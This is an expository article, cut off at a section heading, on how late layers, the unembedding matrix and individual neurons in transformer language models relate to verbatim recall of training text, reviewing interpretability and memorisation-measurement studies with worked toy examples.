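# Late layers, vocabulary directions and the recall of memorised text in transformer language models

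## How a language model turns hidden states into words, and what counts as memorised output

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the opening of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program then picks one piece, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Almost all large language models use the transformer design, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for such models.

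Language models sometimes reproduce stretches of their training text word for word, including computer code, well-known quotations and passages from novels still under copyright. To do this, a model must store information specific to the passage in its weights and turn that information into the right words at the right point. The last few layers of a transformer feed directly into the matrix that produces the words, so they are the natural place to look for the second step. Researchers disagree on whether those layers also store the information. Some experiments suggest that it is stored in early layers and others in late ones, partly because the methods measure different things.

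### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It has 12 layers, with 12 attention heads in each, and 124,439,808 parameters, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which retrains the model from random weights. A *hidden state* is the vector a model holds for one token position at one layer. The first hidden state is the token's row of 768 numbers in an embedding matrix, plus a vector for the token's position. A prompt of 32 tokens therefore gives 32 vectors of 768 numbers, and every layer updates all 32.

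A layer has two parts. Attention comes first. For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, adds up their hidden states in those proportions and passes the result through its own matrices. Information moves between positions only here. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then handles each position by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

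MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Each *MLP neuron* has an input vector, an output vector w and an activation n, which measures how strongly the neuron fires. The activation depends on how well the incoming hidden state matches the input vector, and the neuron adds n times w to the hidden state. Researchers therefore often compare the MLP to a memory in which input vectors are the keys and output vectors are the values. This comparison describes the arithmetic well, but it doesn't show whether any neuron holds something a person would recognise as a stored sentence. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these neurons per layer, 36,864 in all.

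Each part of a layer adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, and the running sum of these additions is the *residual stream*. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel. A layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result, which stays there until a later layer cancels it. The paper reports hints that some neurons do this cancelling, since their output vectors point almost opposite to their input vectors. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, and as many again have yet to read from it. Directions therefore have to serve more than one purpose, which makes it hard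 to say what any one direction represents.

*Late layers* means roughly the last quarter of a model's layers, which is the last 3 of 12 in GPT-2 small and the last 9 of 36 in the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

### From the last hidden state to a word

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The vector then meets the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, writes the step as a dot product, ℓᵢ = uᵢ·h, where h is the hidden state and uᵢ the unembedding vector of token i. The result ℓᵢ is that token's *logit*, its raw score. A function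 called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix has about 38.6 million entries, 31 per cent of the model's parameters. The model uses the same matrix as its embedding. Elhage and colleagues warn that, despite its name, the unembedding should not invert the embedding. If a model sends the embedding of "Barack" straight to the output, it should predict "Obama", not "Barack" again.

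An example with two dimensions and three tokens shows the arithmetic. It ignores normalisation at first. Let the unembedding vectors be (2, 0) for *milk*, (1, 1) for *wine* and (1, −1) for *water*, and let the hidden state be (1, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 1, and softmax gives milk a probability of about 0.58. Now let a neuron in the last layer add (1, 0), or let a different one add (0, 2):

| Hidden state | Logits: milk, wine, water | Probabilities |
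|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), at the start | 2, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| (2, 0), after a neuron adds (1, 0) | 4, 2, 2 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| (1, 2), after a neuron adds (0, 2) | 2, 3, −1 | 0.27, 0.72, 0.01 |

The neuron that adds (1, 0) makes the model more confident in milk, which already ranked first. The neuron that adds (0, 2) changes the top-ranked word from milk to wine, because it raises wine's logit above milk's, which stays at 2.

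Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues explain that multiplying the original embedding and the output of every attention head and MLP by the unembedding matrix, then adding the results, gives the model's logits. Multiplying any internal vector, such as a single neuron's output vector, by the same matrix gives its *vocabulary projection*, which shows which tokens' logits the vector raises or lowers. When applied to the hidden states of intermediate layers, this is called the *logit lens*. Each term in the sum measures only a component's direct contribution. A neuron in layer 2 also changes the inputs to layers 3 to 12, but that indirect effect is counted in the later layers' terms. A method that ranks layers by direct contribution will therefore tend to favour late layers, even where they pass on information from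 an early one.

Normalisation complicates the sum because its divisor depends on the whole vector. The usual workaround is to treat the divisor as a constant, but in the milk example that would be a serious mistake. RMSNorm turns both (1, 0) and (2, 0) into (1.41, 0), so the neuron that raised the probability of milk from 0.58 to 0.79 would have no effect. If the hidden state instead starts at (1, 0, 1), and every token's output vector is zero in the third coordinate, the neuron raises the probability from 0.63 to 0.70, because it increases the first coordinate's share of the vector's length. In a real model, then, a late neuron's effect on the output depends partly on components of the residual stream that don't contribute directly to any token's score.

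### Subspaces, singular vectors and gradients

Most work on late layers deals with groups of directions. A *subspace* is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one, the *projector* P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in their subspace, and I − UUᵀ keeps the rest. With the single direction (1, 0), the hidden state (1, 2) splits into (1, 0) and (0, 2).

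Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, measure how much of a hidden state lies in a subspace by the ratio ‖Uᵀh‖² / ‖h‖², which is 1/5 here. This ratio needs a baseline because even a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures k/d of a vector's squared length on average. In GPT-2 small, 20 random directions would capture 2.6 per cent. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses a similar control in its experiments on a bracket-matching task. One intervention keeps only a specified subspace of a component's output, and another deletes that subspace. The paper also applies both interventions to five random subspaces of the same size. Deleting a subspace is a form of *ablation*, which means switching off or replacing part of a model to see what changes.

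*Singular value decomposition* (SVD), the standard way to find a matrix's main directions, factors any matrix into two sets of perpendicular directions and a list of strengths, the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The first k directions span a k-dimensional subspace that captures as much of the matrix as any subspace of that size can. For the toy unembedding matrix, with the three token vectors as rows, the strengths are √6 ≈ 2.45 along (1, 0) and √2 ≈ 1.41 along (0, 1). Moving along the stronger direction changes all three tokens' scores the same way, milk's by twice as much as the others. Only the weaker direction separates wine from water, so a researcher who kept just the stronger one would retain three quarters of the matrix by squared size but could no longer tell those two tokens apart.

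Guda tested eighteen language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the unembedding vector of the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the directions along which hidden states vary most. The amount of variation along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much that direction affects the next word.

A *gradient* gives the rate at which a quantity changes for a small step in each direction. At the hidden state (1, 0), the gradient of milk's log-probability is (0.42, 0), so a small step along the first axis raises the log-probability by 0.42 times the step, and a small step along the second leaves it unchanged. This estimate is accurate only for small steps. For the neuron's full step of (1, 0), it predicts a probability of 0.88, but the true probability is 0.79. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, and each training step shifts the weights slightly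 in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable.

### "Lexical subspace" and "projector subspace"

Neither expression has a settled meaning, and papers that use similar terms can be about either the model's input or its output. Three such papers are about input. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, use "lexical identity subspace" for directions that register which word form the model has just read, such as the string "bank", whether the sentence is about rivers or money. The "token" subspaces in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* concern how words are written. *Keep It CALM* (2026), on image generators, starts from a "lexical set" of strings and takes the leading singular vectors of their embeddings.

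On the output side, *HARP* (2025) calls the part of a hidden state that the unembedding matrix captures "semantic" and the remainder "reasoning". In practice, this split needs a cut-off. In a model of GPT-2 small's shape, the 50,257 token vectors will ordinarily span all 768 dimensions, so every direction has some effect on the output. Guda uses "prediction direction" for the unembedding vector of the token that the model currently predicts. The bracket-matching experiments use separate terms for input and output directions. TOKEN directions come from first-layer MLP outputs, and ANSWER directions come from the unembedding vectors of closing brackets.

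"Projector" is ambiguous. Many engineers call the unembedding matrix the LM head or the output projection, as *Prometheus Mind* (2026) does, so a "projector subspace" could be the set of directions to which that matrix responds. In linear algebra, a projector is the matrix UUᵀ that projects vectors onto a subspace. Every subspace has one, so in this sense "projector subspace" just means "subspace". *Keep It CALM* uses this second sense when it measures "projector overlap", the degree to which two subspaces coincide.

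From here on, *projector* means only UUᵀ, and *unembedding matrix* means the matrix that produces logits. A *lexical subspace* is one whose directions carry the identity of particular tokens. We specify each time whether the model has read those tokens or is about to predict them.

### What counts as memorised output

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) gives a version of the usual definition of memorisation. A model has (n, k)-memorised an n-token training sequence if, given the first k tokens, it reproduces the remaining n − k exactly under greedy decoding. *Greedy decoding* means always taking the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text.

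*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) prompts a model with 32 tokens from its training data and counts the sequence as memorised if the model reproduces the next 32 exactly. The memorisation score is the share of those 32 positions where the model's output matches the training text. Across twenty models, most sequences scored low, but there was a sharp spike at a perfect score. In StarCoder, a family of models for programming, nearly 10 per cent of the sampled sequences had perfect scores, while rates in other families were up to a hundred times lower. Code, mathematical notation and similar structured text made up about three quarters of what the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised by this measure.

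That last figure suggests a weakness in the definition, which can count predictable text as memorised. Code is repetitive, and a competent model can often continue a program correctly, even if it has never seen that program, because only one continuation makes sense. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a training sentence that reads "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Any decent model will confidently predict "is", but only a model that has seen the sentence will confidently predict the digits. They therefore compare the log-probability that a model gives each token with the log-probability from a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. The difference is near zero for "is" and large for the digits.

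Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that exact reproduction of a text does not establish either memorisation or extraction. They define *memorisation* as a model giving a specific training sequence unusually high probability, a sign that its weights encode information about that sequence. They define *extraction* as using a prompt to get the model to reproduce a memorised sequence. In their extreme case, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, did so correctly for 70.1 per cent of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of 3,000 passages written after its training had ended.

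Even subtle tests for extraction can count text that the model never memorised. One published test searches for an odd string of tokens that makes the model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using a somewhat relaxed criterion for success, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B passed this test for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's release.

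Their remedy is to run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen and measure how often it appears to succeed there. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the cutoff, gave the 32-billion-parameter base model the first 50 tokens of each, and let it continue with greedy decoding. When a match required only ten further tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones, so predictability accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. When a match required 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

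The same comparison works with probabilities in place of yes-or-no matches. A researcher scores the unseen passages, chooses a threshold that at most, say, one in a thousand of them exceeds, and claims memorisation only for training passages above it. If the two groups are alike, an unseen passage has at most that chance of being wrongly classed as memorised. On this basis the evidence for memorisation was stronger at 50 tokens than at ten (2.64 per cent of passages against 1.06, after subtracting the false-positive rate), although the raw reproduction rate was higher at ten. The test is deliberately one-sided, so a passage below the threshold may still be memorised in a way that this prompt does not bring out. This complicates studies of model internals, many of which contrast "memorised" with "unmemorised" training text and identify the unmemorised text only by the model's failure to reproduce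 it.

Calibration depends on how closely the comparison text matches the book being tested, and a good match can be hard to find. For *The Hunger Games*, Cooper and colleagues used a 2025 novel by the same author, but had to remove its quotations from Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen. No matched text can exist for the Sherlock Holmes stories. Other researchers argue that extraction is altogether unreliable as evidence, because models can complete passages absent from their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that those experiments left near-copies of the passages in the training data. This seems right for much-quoted text such as the US Constitution, and in any case a calibrated threshold already allows for some success on unseen text.

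Applied to whole books, the comparison also shows that a model can memorise more text than anyone could practically extract. Llama 3.1 70B never assigned passages from matched unseen books a probability above a ceiling of between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, so even a very improbable 50-token continuation can be evidence of memorisation. By that standard the model has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A passage at the 10⁻²¹ threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take longer than the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term *extractable memorisation* for text that clears the matched threshold and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. In what follows, *memorised output* means a continuation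 that reproduces training text because the model was trained on it. Few of the experiments on model internals include the control needed to show that training was the cause.

Whether a study uses greedy decoding or probability also affects what it can detect about late layers. Suppose that each of the 32 tokens in a continuation has a probability of 0.58, like milk in the example, and that a late neuron raises each probability to 0.79. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage with or without the neuron. Under random sampling, the chance of getting the whole passage is about one in 46 million without the neuron and one in 2,100 with it. An exact-match test using greedy decoding would therefore show no effect, while a test based on probability would show that the neuron makes the passage more than 20,000 times as likely. The neuron may still hold nothing specific to the passage, since adding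 (1, 0) would raise the score of milk by the same amount in any sentence.

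## What the output matrix and neuron weights show without running the model

A trained model's weights are fixed, so a researcher can study them without choosing any text to feed in. The unembedding matrix is a natural place to start because each of its vectors belongs to a known token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to this matrix in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Miyashita argues that the procedure, which takes five lines of code, exposes what a model was trained on, and recommends it as a safety check before release. The token lists it produces are striking, but they support weaker conclusions than Miyashita draws, and none about memorised passages.

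### Token clusters in the unembedding matrix

The decomposition gives every token a score for each direction, proportional to the change in the token's logit when the hidden state moves along that direction. Miyashita read the twenty highest-scoring tokens for each of the thirty strongest directions in each model. In GPT-OSS-120B, punctuation and words such as "the", "and" and "to" score highest on the strongest direction. On some other directions, the highest-scoring tokens are capitalised words from technical specifications (VALID, REQUIRED), programming terms (Arguments, Dependencies) or Chinese characters. In Gemma, words printed with the long s ("myſelf", "houſe", "Monſieur"), which English printers gave up around 1800, score highest on the first, fifth and sixth directions. In Qwen, the most coherent lists are of Korean characters, and most of the others mix unrelated languages and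 topics.

Miyashita measures tightness with a *vocabulary cluster score*, the average cosine similarity between the unembedding vectors of the twenty tokens. A score of 1 means the vectors all point the same way. Gemma's old spellings score 0.88 and Qwen's Korean characters about 0.65, while GPT-OSS's punctuation scores 0.30 in the main results and 0.41 in the appendix. As Miyashita notes, the score doesn't distinguish tokens that share a meaning from tokens that share only an alphabet. It also needs a baseline from randomly chosen tokens, which the paper doesn't give.

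The three models also differ in how far the first singular value exceeds the second:

| Model | Vocabulary | Hidden size | First and second singular values | Ratio | Input and output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 21.76, 11.44 | 1.90 | separate |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 409.66, 107.16 | 3.82 | shared |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 1,536 | 135.43, 22.88 | 5.92 | shared |

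The ratio is a poor guide to how a model chooses words, because it can change a lot while the predictions stay the same. If all the token vectors have a component in common, that component produces a large first singular value, but it raises every logit equally and so doesn't change the probabilities. The toy matrix for milk, wine and water had strengths of 2.45 along (1, 0) and 1.41 along (0, 1). Subtracting the average token vector, (1.33, 0), from all three changes no probability, yet the strengths become 0.82 and 1.41, which makes the second direction the stronger one. The ratio is therefore too weak as evidence for the "design philosophies" Miyashita sees in these numbers, where Gemma's few dominant directions make its output easy to control and Qwen's steep drop reflects lightly curated data.

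In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that the first direction in Meta's Llama 2 models mostly tracks how common each token is. GPT-OSS's first list fits that pattern, since it is full of the most common tokens in English. Gemma's first list could come from the rare end of a similar scale, because the decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction and Miyashita's code lists tokens from only one end.

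The ratios also differ with *weight tying*, the use of one matrix for both input and output, which is unrelated to curation. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are tied, while GPT-OSS-120B has two separate matrices. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the similarity between token embeddings in dozens of open models and found a group whose average similarity was well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in that group were tied. A high average similarity implies a large common component and hence a large first singular value. Three models are too few to separate the effects of tying, size and training data.

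Tying also raises the question of whether a cluster describes the tokens a model reads or the ones it predicts. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. They fitted a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied one, then measured the cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its tied vector. The average was 0.719 for the untied output matrix and 0.525 for the untied input matrix. The same comparison between GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which is not, gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

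Lopardo and colleagues' explanation is that the output side dominates early training. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70 per cent of the gradient reaching the shared matrix came from its use as an unembedding. When they multiplied the input gradients by five, the matrix moved slightly in the expected direction. By step 10,000 its similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Such a small effect, with one training run per setting, is weak evidence for the cause. The shared matrix's closer resemblance to the output matrix is a much larger effect and appears in several model families, so it seems reasonable to treat Gemma's and Qwen's clusters as mainly about output.

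### From old spellings to training data

Miyashita infers from the long-s cluster that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of digitised books from before the nineteenth century. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from strings that are common in a sample of text. Gemma's sample probably did include old books, because "myſelf" is unlikely to be common enough in modern web pages to become a single token. But that sample may differ from the text used to train the model.

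GPT-OSS-120B shows this mismatch, as its vocabulary contains many Chinese strings from lottery and gambling spam. Miyashita measures the length of each token's vector by adding up its size along all the singular directions. These strings score about 0.87, against an average of 9.95. Miyashita attributes such *glitch tokens* to strings that were common in the tokeniser's training text but rare in the model's.

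A tight cluster also doesn't show that the model saw its tokens often. Suppose the model gives token i probability pᵢ when the hidden state is h. A training step moves the token's vector in proportion to (1 − pᵢ)h if i is the actual next token, and to −pᵢh if it isn't. For a token that almost never occurs, the update is almost always the second kind, and training moves all such tokens away from much the same hidden states. Their vectors can therefore end up close together even if the tokens have nothing else in common. Miyashita describes something like this in Qwen, where a large group of Thai, Arabic, Hebrew and other tokens have nearly identical, minimal scores. In some of Gemma's directions, old spellings appear next to fragments of program code, so rarity may partly explain that cluster.

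Even if the cluster did come from thousands of old books, it would not show that Gemma had memorised a sentence from any of them. The unembedding matrix uses the same token vectors in every context, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same set of vectors. Together with the embedding matrix, it can favour certain pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But a longer passage needs a hidden state that selects the right token at each position, and other weights produce those hidden states. Work that uses singular value decomposition to look for memorised text therefore applies it to MLP weights.

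Miyashita also compared the base versions of Gemma and Qwen with their instruct versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. Gemma's matrix hardly changed, with cluster scores differing by less than 0.003 in all thirty directions. In Qwen, several lists changed. The second direction went from brackets (score 0.33) to words in several languages (0.23). Miyashita concludes that post-training reassigned part of Qwen's output space, but the lists may exaggerate the change. Qwen's singular values are close together from the second (22.88) to the twentieth (14.31), so a small change in the matrix can mix these directions. If a direction changed sign, its list would also be replaced by the tokens at the opposite end. Comparing the subspaces spanned by groups of directions, rather than individual directions, would largely avoid both problems.

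Some of Qwen's lists contain words that Miyashita judged unfit to print. Miyashita takes their presence in both versions as proof that post-training doesn't remove the problem. But every token has an unembedding vector, whether or not the model ever uses it. Training can teach a model to avoid a word by changing the hidden states that would select it, without changing the word's own vector. Gemma's instruct version learned to follow instructions with almost the same output matrix as the base model.

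### Weak directions and confidence

These three models have between 70 and 111 tokens for each hidden dimension. The token vectors therefore can't all be perpendicular, so raising one token's logit along its own vector also changes the logits of other tokens. In the models with the best-separated embeddings, Guha puts the usual limit on similarity between unrelated tokens at about 0.09. At that level, raising one token's logit by 10 would raise an unrelated token's logit by up to 0.9, if the two vectors were equally long. Almost every direction changes some logits, so directions are "lexical" to different degrees, depending on how strongly they change the logits and how few tokens account for the change.

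The directions with the smallest singular values hardly affect the logits. Cancedda calls the weakest 5 per cent "dark", or 256 of the 5,120 directions in Llama 2 13B. Experiments on the running model showed that these directions have a use that can't be seen from the output matrix alone. An early MLP (layer 3, counting from 0, of 40) adds a very large vector, almost entirely within the dark directions, to the hidden state of the first token. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to pick up still has to attend somewhere, and it attends to this first token, which is then called an *attention sink*.

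Filtering out the dark directions after an early layer made the model's predictions much worse. Cancedda then swapped the filtered parts of hidden states between texts instead of deleting them. The first token's hidden state is the same for every text, so the swap left the sink intact, and including the dark directions in the swap no longer made a sudden difference. With the sink preserved, deleting a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the average loss per token only from 2.47 to 2.74.

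A few neurons in the last layer adjust the model's confidence through weak directions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 small's output matrix fall almost to zero at around the 755th of 768, leaving about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on any token. These neurons have unusually large output vectors that point almost entirely along those directions. The added length increases the divisor in the final normalisation, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the probabilities more even. Researchers call them *entropy neurons*, after the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

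In the toy example, milk has a probability of 0.63 after RMSNorm when the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), where the third coordinate adds nothing to any token's logit. A neuron that adds (0, 0, 2) lowers this to 0.46, although milk still ranks first. The same drop at every token of a 32-token memorised continuation would make the passage about 18,000 times less likely under random sampling.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it substantially changed the results for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. Vocabulary projection would therefore miss most of what these neurons do. The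 same type of neuron also appears in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Pythia models.

The paper also identifies *token-frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, shifting the model towards or away from guessing common tokens. Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons could both affect how readily a model reproduces training text, but the closest experiment used passages repeated within a prompt, which the model can copy from their earlier occurrence. The entropy neurons made the model less confident on these passages, apparently as a hedge against confident mistakes.

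### What a single neuron promotes

Many output vectors favour recognisable groups of tokens. The standard account is *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). If we ignore normalisation, a neuron with activation n and output vector w multiplies the weight of token i in the softmax by exp(n uᵢ·w), where uᵢ is the token's vector in the output matrix. The products uᵢ·w form the neuron's vocabulary projection, which is the same for every text, whereas the activation varies. The output weights can therefore show which tokens a neuron favours, but not which passages activate it.

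Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer from GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns among each neuron's thirty top tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The students assigned 37 per cent of GPT-2's top tokens to a concept, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors with matching statistics. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. Neurons with clear token patterns appeared in every layer, so such a pattern does not by itself indicate a late-layer function.

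A second experiment, on a larger GPT-2, examined how tokens become the top prediction and how they lose that place. When an MLP moved the eventual prediction to the top, its ten largest contributions raised that token's score by 1.3 each on average. When a leading token lost its place, the average contribution to its score was still slightly positive, at 0.1. Tokens mostly lost the top place because other tokens' scores rose more. This is still a useful description of how MLPs build a prediction, and later attempts to edit output vectors rely on it. But well over half of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept that the students could name.

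One reason is that a neuron can serve several purposes at once. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for separating them. It relies on *kurtosis*, a statistic that is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation. A bell curve scores 0 on the version the paper uses. A vector that raised 20 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens equally and left the others unchanged would score about 12,800.

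Kurtosis seems to pick out meaningful directions. Earlier research had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. In OLMo 2 7B, kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early in training, and was highest in the middle and final layers by the end.

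ROTATE starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for a rotated copy whose vocabulary projection has high kurtosis, with a penalty for straying far from the original. This rotated copy is called a *vocabulary channel*. The method then masks the tokens that dominate the channel and repeats the search until it has fifty channels. Without the masking, it keeps finding the same one. It must also exclude known glitch tokens from the start, because the search would otherwise move toward their extreme vectors. The fifty channels nearly reconstruct the original vector, and runs from different random starting points find much the same set.

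One Gemma-2-2B neuron has separate output channels for "negative" and "positive", for "wasn't" and "didn't", and for "until" in several languages. Its activation can be positive or negative, so it promotes the first group in technical text about signs and comparisons and the other two in phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817".

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model describe each input channel, then write 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. The matching examples activated the neuron significantly more strongly for 46 to 71 per cent of channels, depending on the layer. The figure was 33 to 49 per cent for sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts, and 17 to 25 per cent for random descriptions. Removing a channel from the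 neuron's input weights nearly eliminated the neuron's response to text that matched the channel and barely changed its response to other text.

For output channels, they inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt in place of a word and had the model repeat it. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in the model's response. Removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average, with a wide spread. Part of the drop follows from the method, since subtracting a direction lowers the scores of the tokens it favours most. The difference between removing a token's own channel and removing another is better evidence that the channels are separable, although a neuron's output vector doesn't normally stand in for a whole word.

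The top tokens of a channel mostly rank far from the top for the neuron as a whole. In a sample of input vectors from Gemma, their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to what random tokens would give. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that the method finds content that ordinary projection misses, and the tests on input channels support this interpretation. But the low ranks also mean that a channel's top tokens are a poor guide to the neuron's total effect on the logits.

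The four main test layers are layers 18 and 22 of 32 in Llama and layers 4 and 18 of 26 in Gemma, none of which is late. A wider check included Gemma's layer 24. A language model judge could pick the right channel description from five for 37 per cent of a sample of strongly activating texts at that layer, compared with 60 per cent at layer 18 and 20 per cent by chance. So the method explains neurons near the output less completely, even though kurtosis is high there. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't cover neurons that regulate confidence, because they don't favour particular words.

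### The vocabulary of attention heads

Attention heads also write to the residual stream, each within a small subspace determined by its output matrix. In GPT-2 small, this subspace has 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much two such subspaces overlap by multiplying their projectors, P and P′, and summing the diagonal entries of the product. The result, tr(PP′), is 64 for identical subspaces, about 5.3 for random ones and 0 for perpendicular ones.

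Unlike an earlier measure from Elhage and colleagues, this one gives no extra weight to directions with large singular values. It was better at identifying heads that other researchers had linked to a name-prediction task, with an average precision–recall score of 0.395, against 0.265 for the earlier measure. A quarter of all heads had been linked to the task, so the earlier measure did little better than chance.

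To find a head's vocabulary, Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's vector, scale the result to length one and project it onto the head's subspace. The longer the projection, the more closely they associate the token with the head. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size would give a length of about 0.29. Many of the resulting token lists make sense for heads in the middle and late layers, but those for early heads are harder to interpret. Counting the model's 12 layers from 0, one head in layer 10 is associated with political words and one in layer 9 with personal pronouns.

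The lists show which tokens a head can affect, but a length has no sign, so the head might lower those tokens' logits rather than raise them. Yamagiwa and colleagues tallied which tokens each head promoted on ordinary web text and found no meaningful pattern. They thought this was because most contexts had little connection to a head's top tokens. It remains unclear whether the head with the political vocabulary makes political words more likely.

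## Where a model keeps the identity of words

When a language model reads "Barack", its early layers have to register that token, and by the last layer the hidden state has to favour "Obama" as the next token. The model can lose the current token's identity while it gains the next token's. To tell these two changes apart, researchers run models on text and try to read each token's identity from the hidden states.

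### The token just read and the token to come

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) gave an early account of how information about tokens changes across layers in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained small transformers of the same design on the same text for different tasks. They then grouped the hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about a token. In the model that predicted the next word, information about the current token fell with depth and information about the next token rose.

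Another of their models learned to restore hidden or altered words. On intact text, where the right answer at each position is the input word, this model first lost information about the word and then recovered it in the top two layers. The training task therefore seems to determine which token's identity the last layers hold. The measurements cover only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, so rare words may behave differently.

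Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, studied how the next token's identity appears in the hidden states of 12-layer models with GPT-2 small's shape. On average, the final prediction became the top decoded token at layer 9.2 and remained so. At 39 per cent of positions, this happened only at the last layer. The rotation that best mapped the hidden states before this change onto those after it accounted for only 38 per cent of the change. The hidden states also became 1.74 times as long, which no rotation can produce. In these models, then, the late layers mostly add the predicted token to the earlier content instead of converting that content into it. A late hidden state could therefore carry the current token as well.

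### Probes for the current word

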